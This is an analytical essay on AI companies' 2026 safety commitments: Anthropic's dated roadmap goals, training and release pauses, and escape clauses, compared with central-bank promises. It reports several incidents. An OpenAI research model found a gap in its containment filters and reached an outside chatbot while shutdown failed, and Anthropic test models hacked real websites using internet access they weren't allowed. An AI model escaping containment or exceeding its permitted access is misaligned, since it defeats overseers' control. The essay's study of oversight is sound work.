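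Some of this could be coincidence. With eight revisions in 34 months, the chance that one falls within the eight days before any given date is about 6%. That is low, but the footnote and the activation may both have resulted from the same preparations for Opus 4. Time inconsistency fits these two episodes better than an endgame does, because it doesn't require a final period. But it can't fully explain them, because Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards and kept them when it rewrote everything else.

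Version 3.0 is easier to defend as an honest revision. Anthropic publicly announced the change and gave its reasons, and critics could compare the texts. Whether the company would have accepted the change in 2023 depends on what it had learned since. It had discovered how laborious ASL-3 was and had watched governments decline to regulate strictly. But its main argument, that rivals might overtake a cautious company, was not new. Version 1 already contained an emergency exception in case a competitor acted recklessly. Anthropic also told the public in 2023 that safeguards would come first and put its doubts in a footnote, whereas the Bank of England had stressed from the start how little it was promising with its threshold.

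A single firm could have kept the promise in one sense, because a company can decline to train or release a model without anyone's help. Security against a foreign government is harder, and Karnofsky may be right that no one can yet reach the strictest level. In May 2025, however, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards in version 2.2 were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later it no longer promised to reach the next level of security alone.

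In another sense the claim is more persuasive. Stopping is possible, but it may not make the world safer if a more careless company takes the lead. A central bank has no rival that will inflate in its place, so any temptation it has is to do harm for its own gain, whereas a developer might break this promise even if it cared only about safety. But any ambitious company can make the same argument, and Anthropic benefits from being believed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and notes its warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, the threshold that was once supposed to trigger Anthropic's strictest safeguards is also close to its commercial goal, so it could hardly have promised to stop there unless its competitors had to stop as well.

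## Anthropic's dated safety goals in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped promising to pause and began publishing safety goals with due dates. It logs every change to these goals and keeps the old wording online, so anyone can count how often it met or moved a deadline or dropped a goal.

By 19 October, the log in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its list of dated goals, had twelve entries, and seven goals had reached an outcome. By the company's own account, it finished five by their original deadlines. It postponed another ten days before the deadline, moving the date back by four and a half months. It retired the remaining goal 18 days after its deadline, having done part of the work less thoroughly than planned.

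### Why publish deadlines that don't bind

Anthropic wants the roadmap to act as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), some safety work requires cooperation and sometimes sacrifices from several departments, and can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". A published date gives a security team an argument when it needs researchers to change how they work, because the company would have to record any delay in public. Anthropic thinks its earlier policy acted as a forcing function while the company was building its ASL-3 safeguards.

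The roadmap is therefore a mild remedy for time inconsistency. Managers can still move engineers off a promised safeguard, but they have to explain why in the log. The policy describes the goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that the company will openly grade. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

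The log deters delay only if the people who read it care about delays. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the complete roadmap, while the public version leaves out details that might help attackers or competitors. In February, Anthropic gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations of the policy. The pressure to meet a date may therefore come mostly from colleagues, and outsiders can't observe it.

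Anthropic has one rule limiting revisions, which says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Changes that reflect a better understanding of the risks are allowed. But the rule does not apply if Anthropic could meet a goal and would rather use its staff for something else, which is the danger the forcing function is supposed to address.

### Seven goals and their outcomes

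The table combines the roadmap's log with *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of old wording. It counts the launch of the security "moonshots" and the two projects that followed as three goals, although the archive lists them under one heading.

| Goal | First target date | Change before the date, and days left | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three security moonshots | 1 April 2026 | None | Two projects under way, as logged on 2 April | Anthropic |
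| Write a report on data retention, then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | 1 April 2026 for the report | None | Report finished on 29 March; no new goal, as announced on 5 May | Anthropic; the report is internal |
| Moonshot: plan an isolated research environment | 15 May 2026 | 5 May, 10 days left: moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without matching physical security | Anthropic |
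| Moonshot: build a prototype that ties outputs to a model's weights | 30 September 2026 | None | Achieved, under a new name | Anthropic |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July | Anthropic; the proposals are public |
| Check that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | 10 July, 83 days left: one requirement reworded | Retired on 19 October, partly less thorough than intended | Anthropic |
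| Find more ways around safeguards than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October, 87 days early | Anthropic, using its own comparison |

### The delayed moonshot

The moonshots are exploratory projects to protect Anthropic against the world's best-resourced attackers. One was to explore, on a very small scale, how the company's main work would run on networks cut off from the outside world, with comparably strong physical security. The first phase required only an inventory of the components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May.

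On 5 May Anthropic moved that date to 30 September. It wanted the resources for another goal, a long list of internal security improvements due in July 2027, which it judged would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

The change doesn't break the rule, because Anthropic chose to delay and didn't say it was unable to finish. Commercial work didn't displace the project either, as far as one can tell from the log. But the exchange is hard to check. Outsiders can see the 138-day delay, but Anthropic left the other goal's date at July 2027, so it didn't promise to finish that work any sooner. The original wording allowed the company to lower the project's priority only on the basis of what it learned in the first phase, which it had not yet completed.

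In October Anthropic reported that it had made the inventory and built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". The first phase hadn't strictly required any physical security, so the company did more than that phase required but only part of the project as described. The archive page marks the moonshots as completed. By October Anthropic was also planning to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", which is surprising given its doubts in May. The postponed work may have helped change its mind, in which case the delay also postponed that change.

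The log also helps to rule out a second delay. Until 29 July, Anthropic's heading for the moonshots gave one of the dates as 15 September. The company then corrected it to 30 September, the date already given in the log's entry for 5 May.

The other moonshot aimed to "sign" a model's outputs so that the company could prove which weights had produced them. This would make it easier to catch an intruder who secretly altered a model. Anthropic reported a working prototype, and said that signing its internal traffic had already caught one harmless glitch. It also changed the name from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because it thought there were several ways to reach the same assurance. Dropping "provable" makes the goal easier to meet, though Anthropic may be right about the alternatives, and it hasn't explained in the log how strong the prototype's check is. It hasn't abandoned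 the stricter approach, since *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which Anthropic published two weeks later, describes cryptographic proofs that would let a customer confirm which model had produced an answer.

### What counted as meeting a goal

Data retention means how long Anthropic keeps customers' conversations. It promises some customers that it keeps nothing, which makes misuse harder to detect. In its summary of this goal, the company said it would write a report and set new roadmap goals based on it, but the details allowed it to announce instead that it would set none, which it did within the six weeks it had given itself. Its reason was that a separate date would not help force progress, since other internal processes would do that. Anthropic was starting a major project on the subject at the time, so it may well have been right. Even so, the decision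 left the public with an undated promise of an explanation instead of a date to check.

The policy goal called for "ambitious policy proposals". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on the company's framework on 10 June, three weeks before the deadline, but Anthropic didn't declare the goal met until a week after the deadline. The framework would make developers test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it would also require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator, which goes beyond the law in California and New York.

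Anthropic had also promised to advocate for such proposals, which is harder to grade. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Publishing a framework in June was enough to meet the goal, regardless of what the company lobbied for in October.

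The result for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, is more impressive. In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could find more ways past its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding such flaws. It then built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of safeguards, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. The system took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

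The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported results only for the biological safeguards. Beating the best submission on each of eight questions also doesn't prove the system would find every kind of weakness that hundreds of people would. Still, Anthropic had stated its test in February and reported figures for it, so readers can see how it reached its verdict.

### The retired alignment goal

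Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public account of how its models should behave. Under the alignment goal, Anthropic would keep the published text up to date and check a sample of its training data against it. It would also assess its models' behaviour, partly with interpretability (examining a model's internal workings), and test these assessments on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

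In July Anthropic loosened the first requirement. It had planned to publish changes to the Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but the 90 days would now start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If the company revised the document on 1 March and deployed the model on 15 June, the publication deadline would move from 30 May to 13 September. Anthropic called this a clarification. There is a case for the change, since a draft that no model has been trained on may not matter much to the public, but it still gives Anthropic more time.

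The goal's date, 1 October, passed without an entry in the log. On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" and reported mixed progress. It had kept the Constitution up to date and used interpretability in all its recent assessments. It had run the check on training data but stopped doing so routinely because the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. It had carried out the tests with misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

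The rule allows Anthropic to drop a useless check. But a check can find nothing because the data is clean or because the check is poor, and the usual way to tell which is to plant bad examples and see whether it flags them. Anthropic reports no such trial in the log. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of the company's August report, lists several disclosed problems with training, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Other reviews may have caught these problems, and the sampling check might not have helped, but the problems make a clean result less reassuring.

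The shortfall in testing is harder to defend. Anthropic gave no reason for it, and in February it had expressed high confidence that it could complete the assessments, except for the parts that relied on interpretability. It could have extended the deadline, as it did for the moonshot, and finished the tests, but it withdrew the goal while it reflected on "which goals are most effective for alignment". This change comes closer than any other in the log to breaking the rule. Whether it does depends on whether Anthropic could have done the tests in time, which it has not said.

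The roadmap covers security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but it has had no dated goal for alignment since 19 October. Three weeks later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research.

### How much seven results can prove

Meeting five of seven goals on time is a respectable record, but it is compatible with quite different degrees of reliability. A company with a 50% chance of meeting each goal would meet at least five about 23% of the time, while a company with a 90% chance would miss two or more about 15% of the time.

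The goals also varied in difficulty. Of the five successes, one was starting some projects and another was writing an internal report, and Anthropic had been "highly confident" of both. A company that chooses its own goals can improve its success rate by choosing easy ones. It is also difficult to say how much work the deadlines forced, because there is no record of what Anthropic would have done without them. For example, Anthropic had good commercial and legal reasons to find holes in its safeguards even without a published date.

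The timing of the changes is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic set the moonshot's May deadline on 2 April, only 43 days ahead, so any postponement had to come fairly close to the date. The twelve log entries fall on only six days, with five entries on 19 October, which suggests that the company reviews its goals in batches. Anthropic's deadlines are usually near enough that the date arrives, unlike most of the Bank of Japan's inflation dates, and the company then has to record something, even if it takes a week or two.

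Anthropic is still the only judge of what it records about its safety goals. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July, requires each risk report to discuss changes to the roadmap and any missed goals. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, so it should cover the October changes. Outside reviewers might then comment, although the policy's examples of what they should examine don't include the roadmap. METR's May review covered only the section on automated research. When Mowshowitz wrote in August, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of that month's report.

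### The goals still open

As of 24 November, the roadmap had five open goals, and none of their dates has passed:

- **15 December 2026:** a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.
- **1 January 2027:** a system that investigates attacks on or through Anthropic's products with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks.
- **1 January 2027:** "eyes on everything", the central record of AI development that the company wants AI to monitor.
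- **15 January 2027:** a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there won't be one.
- **1 July 2027:** a "strong majority" of the planned security improvements, to which Anthropic added data centre and platform security in October.

The monitoring goal shows that a risk can arrive before the date fixed for addressing it. Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought might happen as early as the beginning of 2027. It declared the research threshold met on 10 November, more than seven weeks before the monitoring system was due. The need for such a system was already plain. According to Mowshowitz's review, models in one Anthropic test had hacked real websites on three occasions, using internet access they weren't supposed to have, and the company noticed only when it later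 reviewed its records.

Anthropic has made progress towards the evaluator proposal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then outlined possible legislation on embedded evaluators and the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a 30 November essay that also announced a delay in training. Amodei calls this an "early outline", and it seems to fall short of the proposal due in December, which is supposed to cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence. The January goal is easier to meet, because Anthropic can do so by explaining why it decided against a proposal.

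## Pauses in training and release in 2026

On 30 November 2026, twenty days after telling investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. OpenAI had already halted some of its training twice that year. In each case the company itself decided to stop. These pauses are hold-until promises, like Australia's yield target, but most last days or weeks rather than years.

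| Pause | What stopped | What could continue | What ends it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | Two weeks passed | Over before OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and testing the most capable models, and running them with tools | Work on less capable models | OpenAI validates its fixes and finishes more adversarial testing | Ended on 1 October |
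| Anthropic, training | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied | In force |
| Anthropic, release | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Better filters against misuse | In force |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | The same research with older models | 14 days after training | Adopted as an experiment |

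### Two weeks that OpenAI disclosed afterwards

In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. During the pause, staff attacked the company's own research systems to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

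The two weeks were already over, so OpenAI had made no promise about them that it could break. In the same post, it did commit to keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs gave more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it set no date and didn't say how much evidence would be enough. Many other jobs involving Astra stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better-protected systems. That condition is easier to judge, at least for people inside the company, who can check which system a job runs on.

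OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic had rewritten its own policy at a similar point in February. OpenAI said its revision would extend the safeguards. Outsiders can check that claim once they can compare the texts.

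### Eleven days in September

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

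A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The run appears to have continued for about two hours beyond that limit. OpenAI had nothing to gain from those two hours, so this looks like a failure of equipment and attention rather than a deliberate choice to continue.

OpenAI announced the pause several days later. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It abandoned the run that had produced the escaping model and planned a new run. On 28 September it also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems.

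That day OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework for such documents. Three days later, on 1 October, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October after an 11-day pause but didn't announce it until 23 October, when Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it. By the time work resumed, the company had tightened its security and barred frontier training from the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI reported that its strongest models continually test the containment and that a central system can stop a job's output within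 35 seconds of an order to halt. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job should stop automatically, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds, because in September hours passed before anyone intervened. The November post was published seven weeks after the restart, so it doesn't establish that all of these safeguards were in place on 1 October.

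OpenAI ended the pause on the terms it had set, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them. The day before it announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported. Every large computer system has flaws, so their findings don't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon, but they do suggest that an outside check before 1 October could have been useful.

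### Anthropic's delay, release pause and waiting period

When OpenAI disclosed its summer pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By November it had changed its mind, and Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

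January is the earliest possible start. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress is unsatisfactory by then. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that pause has no end date.

The waiting period applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". For 14 days after training such a model, Anthropic won't use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge in full and considers 14 days hopelessly short. The pledge also lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capabilities. A project to make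 a model more reliable, for example, could count as safety work or as product improvement. And because Anthropic adopted the wait "as an experiment", it could end it without breaking its word.

### How little a six-week delay may delay

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of the 42-day training delay using its model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of its length, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland attributes the small effect to research and development continuing during the delay. Staff keep finding better methods, which the January run can use.

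A wait has more effect if it applies before each new model can be used for research, because it then recurs with every model and slows work on the next one. The table gives Lifland's calculated delays and the figures for superintelligence from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). All of these figures rest on the assumption that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

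| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. They explain that during each wait researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

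In his essay, Amodei calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic recovers most of the lost time, because the later run starts with better methods.

The estimate also covers only the delay in pretraining. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley stresses that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work. Anthropic delayed pretraining to have protections in place before one model's weights existed, which is a narrower aim than postponing dangerous AI in general. Six weeks of security work could achieve the narrower aim even if capabilities arrived on almost the same day as they would have without the delay.

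### Ending on a date or on a condition

A pause that ends on a set date is easy to check if outsiders can see when work restarts, but the date may come before the planned safety work is finished. Anthropic's roadmap sets a deadline of 1 July 2027 for completing a strong majority of its planned security improvements, about six months after pretraining is due to begin in January. The company may be making the most important improvements first, but it hasn't published a list of what must be ready by January.

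If a company pauses until a condition is met, and judges honestly whether it has been met, the pause lasts as long as the work requires. OpenAI could have spent three days or three months on its September fixes and kept its promise either way. Nobody else had to agree that the fixes were adequate, so outsiders could check only the date of the restart, which OpenAI disclosed three weeks late.

Anthropic's training delay has both an earliest end date and a condition that can only extend it. The Bank of Canada's 2009 promise had the opposite kind of condition, which allowed the bank to raise its interest rate before the stated date. Anthropic's pledge is stricter as written, but the date binds the company only until January. After that, the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic says it is dissatisfied with its own progress.

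### Whether companies keep short pauses because they are cheap

The gain from breaking a pause with a fixed end date shrinks every day. A company that restarts on the first day of a six-week pause saves six weeks, while one that restarts three days before the end saves only three days and does much the same damage to its reputation. A short dated pause should therefore become easier to keep as its deadline nears, while an open-ended pause doesn't get easier in this way.

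In August OpenAI wrote that its restraint had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later said the pause in training and evaluation had hurt it competitively, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company has an obvious reason to emphasise what it gives up by being cautious. OpenAI also spent much of the September pause on repairs. Once a model had found a way out and the shutdown had failed, continuing to train in the same environment would have been reckless, whatever OpenAI had promised.

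Anthropic's delay is a better test because no incident forced it. Investors don't seem to have minded. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters figures showing that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The price had been volatile, though, since the company went public 11 days earlier. Moving more than 100 specialists to safety projects may cost the company more than the six-week delay.

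In February, Anthropic gave up its promise of a pause that could have lasted for years, and in November it adopted a pause of at least six weeks. This supports the idea that developers accept pauses when they lose little by pausing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term and sometimes doesn't. But there is little evidence on whether companies keep such pauses. OpenAI's September pause is the only one of the five that a company announced before it ended and has since completed.

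### What to look for in January

Amodei did not say which day in November pretraining would have started. If it was the 1st, the six weeks end on 13 December, and if it was the 30th, they end on 11 January. A start on or after 11 January would therefore satisfy the timetable whatever the original date, while a start in December would break it. Whether a start in the first ten days of January would satisfy it depends on the original date, which only Anthropic knows.

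Anthropic would also have to show that it had raised its standards, since that was the purpose of the delay. The best evidence would be a description of the new security and alignment requirements, published before the run begins, with confirmation from the METR team inside the company. Anthropic's central monitoring system is due on 1 January, and starting the run without it would make it harder to believe that standards had risen. If Anthropic instead extended the delay and explained which requirement it had not met, that would be the first sign that the condition is binding. An extension without that explanation could equally be due to a shortage of chips.

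A large training run under another name would also breach the pledge. Anthropic can continue smaller-scale research during the delay, so outsiders would need to know the size of its runs to tell permitted research from an early start on the delayed training.

Anthropic would break its promise to pause release if it made a general release without evidence of better filters. It could supply that evidence by repeating its autumn comparison with outside testers and publishing the results for both the old and new filters. A release to a few selected customers would not break the promise as worded.

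The 14-day wait won't apply to the delayed model in January, because its pretraining will only just have begun. The wait applies when Anthropic next finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Outsiders can verify compliance only if the company publishes the day training ended and the day its researchers first used the model for capabilities work.

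## Rival firms, escape clauses and outside enforcement

A central bank that keeps a difficult promise doesn't lose customers to another central bank, because people at home keep using its currency. An AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers, staff and its lead to a rival that doesn't. Competition can therefore lead a developer to break a safety pledge even if the pledge has no deadline.

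### A pledge that fails on the first day

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms racing to dominate a market. A firm that takes safety precautions pays 1 each round. A firm that ignores them pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast. The two firms split a market worth 4 a round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete 100 rounds' worth of work wins a prize of 10,000, which they share if they tie. But a firm that has ignored precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

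With a 50% chance of disaster, these numbers give the first firm the following average payoff per round:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Firm cuts corners | 76.2 | 38.5 |

The firm earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and each earns 38.5, although each would have earned 51 if both had been careful. If they had pledged to take precautions, each would want to break the pledge on the first day, because the payoffs don't depend on the date.

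The conflict exists only at intermediate levels of risk. Below a one-in-three chance of disaster, the firms together earn more by cutting corners, and above about 78% they end up cautious without outside help. Those limits would be a poor guide for regulators, because the payoffs include only the firms' own gains and losses. A disaster that also harmed millions of other people would make caution worthwhile at far lower risk.

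Han and colleagues then let the firms pledge to each other to take precautions. A firm that broke its pledge was slowed down as a sanction, while a firm that declined to pledge faced none. In their simulations this produced more safety in the conflict zone than punishment alone. But imposing the sanction must not slow the careful firm too much. If the sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, a careful firm that gives up 0.3 of its own speed to impose it drops from 1 to 0.7 and stays ahead, but one that gives up a full 1 comes to a halt. An outside body avoids this problem because it isn't in the race.

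### How much competition explains

If a pledge broke because its end date was known, it would hold early on and weaken as the date approached. If it broke because of competition, it would weaken when a rival pulled ahead or seemed likely to, and mainly where keeping the pledge slowed down a product.

By that test, competition does little to explain why xAI's framework was late, since finishing a document would not have delayed Grok 4. Competition may have contributed to OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, because the chips had other profitable uses. But most of Kahn's sources blamed a change in who held power inside the company.

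Anthropic's decision to drop its promised pause is the best candidate for a pledge abandoned because of competition, since the company itself gave that reason. But Anthropic writes in the current version of its policy that the situation it fears, in which careless developers set the pace while a responsible one stands still, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected such rivals. This is consistent with competition as the cause, because a firm in the two-firm table doesn't need to wait for its rival to cut corners either. But nobody can check an explanation based on expected rivals against what any particular rival did.

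Competition can also support a pledge. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A reputation for caution would have to bring in more than 25 a round to outweigh the temptation shown in the table when the rival is careful, and about 38 when the rival is not. Amodei is not a neutral source, and he concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field. Still, Anthropic's training delay in November is some evidence for his view, because the company acted alone.

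### Escape clauses that cost something to use

A developer that worries about rivals can address that worry with an escape clause, a stated condition under which it may depart from its promise. The value of such a clause depends on how much the developer loses by using it.

The inflation example shows why. Suppose the benefit parameter is 4, as before, in 95 years out of 100, and a crisis triples it to 12 in the other five. The temptation to inflate is then 8 in a normal year and 72 in a crisis. Suppose also that the bank promises zero inflation but can break the promise by accepting a penalty of 10. It will do so only in a crisis, when it will choose 12% inflation. The public knows this, so it expects 0.6% inflation every year.

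| Arrangement | Normal year | Crisis year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation without exception | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape clause with a cost of 10 | loss of 2.4 | gain of 54.8 | gain of 0.5 |
| No promise | loss of 9.6 | gain of 19.2 | loss of 8.2 |

If the penalty for using the clause is below 8, the bank uses it every year and the promise is worthless. Above about 19, the rigid promise does better. If a crisis comes more often than one year in six, the clause isn't worth having at any penalty, because the public expects too much inflation in normal years.

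The economist Susanne Lohmann gave the idea its best-known form in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the right to overrule the banker at a fixed cost. In normal times, overruling isn't worth the cost. In an extreme situation, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The government does better with a moderate cost than it would if it could overrule the banker freely or not at all, even though it never uses the power. An escape clause may therefore affect behavior even if nobody has used it.

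OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim. Outsiders can see whether a rival has released something, but they can't easily judge whether the release was high-risk, and OpenAI alone decides. Using the clause would mostly just embarrass OpenAI, and only a little if the public already blames the rival. When OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, the reported reason was that its own models were reaching the critical thresholds, not that a rival had released a high-risk system.

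Anthropic's competitor appendix works the other way round. Under the old policy, the company was bound unless its rivals were reckless. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay its models in only two situations:

- It has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
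- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their safety as far as it can tell.

A race among several developers of similar strength, at least one of which is careless, falls between these cases. The two-firm table shows this situation, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in it. The burden of proof has also moved, because doubt about rivals used to leave the promise in force but now frees Anthropic from it. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

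Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the research threshold, based on models it expected to build, so the first half of the first condition may already hold. The second half depends on how close Anthropic thinks OpenAI and Google are. The appendix was not the stated reason for either the November delay or the 14-day wait.

Another escape clause applies if Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high but goes ahead mainly because its own models add little to it. Anthropic must then publish an analysis of its competitors and of its efforts to encourage regulation, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. In August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, so it did not need this clause for that risk.

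An escape clause that is hard to use restrains a company only if the company has no easier way out, and rewriting the policy is easier. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose the new text, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The Trust can refuse to approve a risk report that relies on rivals' behaviour, but it can't veto a new policy. In February 2026 Anthropic had an escape clause covering reckless behaviour by rivals, and it rewrote the policy without using that clause.

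### Changing a promise with notice

In *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, Clayton and Schaab (2023) ask how a central bank can revise its target honestly when it knows more about the economy than anyone else. They note that such revisions are common. New Zealand has changed its target at least four times since 1990, and Canada reviews its own every five years. In their model, the bank may reset its target as often as it likes, provided it does so one period ahead.

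The bank pays a penalty each period,

$$\text{penalty}_t = b_{t-1}\,(\pi_t - \tau_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_t$ is inflation, $\tau_{t-1}$ is the target and $b_{t-1}$ is the charge for each point of inflation above it. The subscripts carry the argument. The bank fixed both the target and the charge in the previous period, so when the time comes to act it can't change either. It can change next period's, but the public hasn't yet settled its expectations for next period, so the bank still bears the full consequences of raising them. Its interests and the government's differ over this period and agree about all later ones.

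The rule also discourages the bank from misleading people. A bank would like the public to expect low inflation, because it can then get more output for the same inflation today. But if it understates the inflation it foresees, it gets a lower target and expects a larger penalty next period. In the model, the two effects cancel exactly, but only if firms and the government have the same information. If some firms know more, the rule must also penalize the bank for changing its target.

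How much notice a central bank should give depends on how far ahead people plan. If decisions today depend on inflation over the next five years, the bank should give five years' notice. Clayton and Schaab calculate that almost all the promises worth making fall within five years, which supports Canada's schedule. In an earlier version of the paper, Clayton and Schaab (2022) suggest the result could apply wherever "moving goal posts" make sense because one side has lasting private information and the other acts on expectations.

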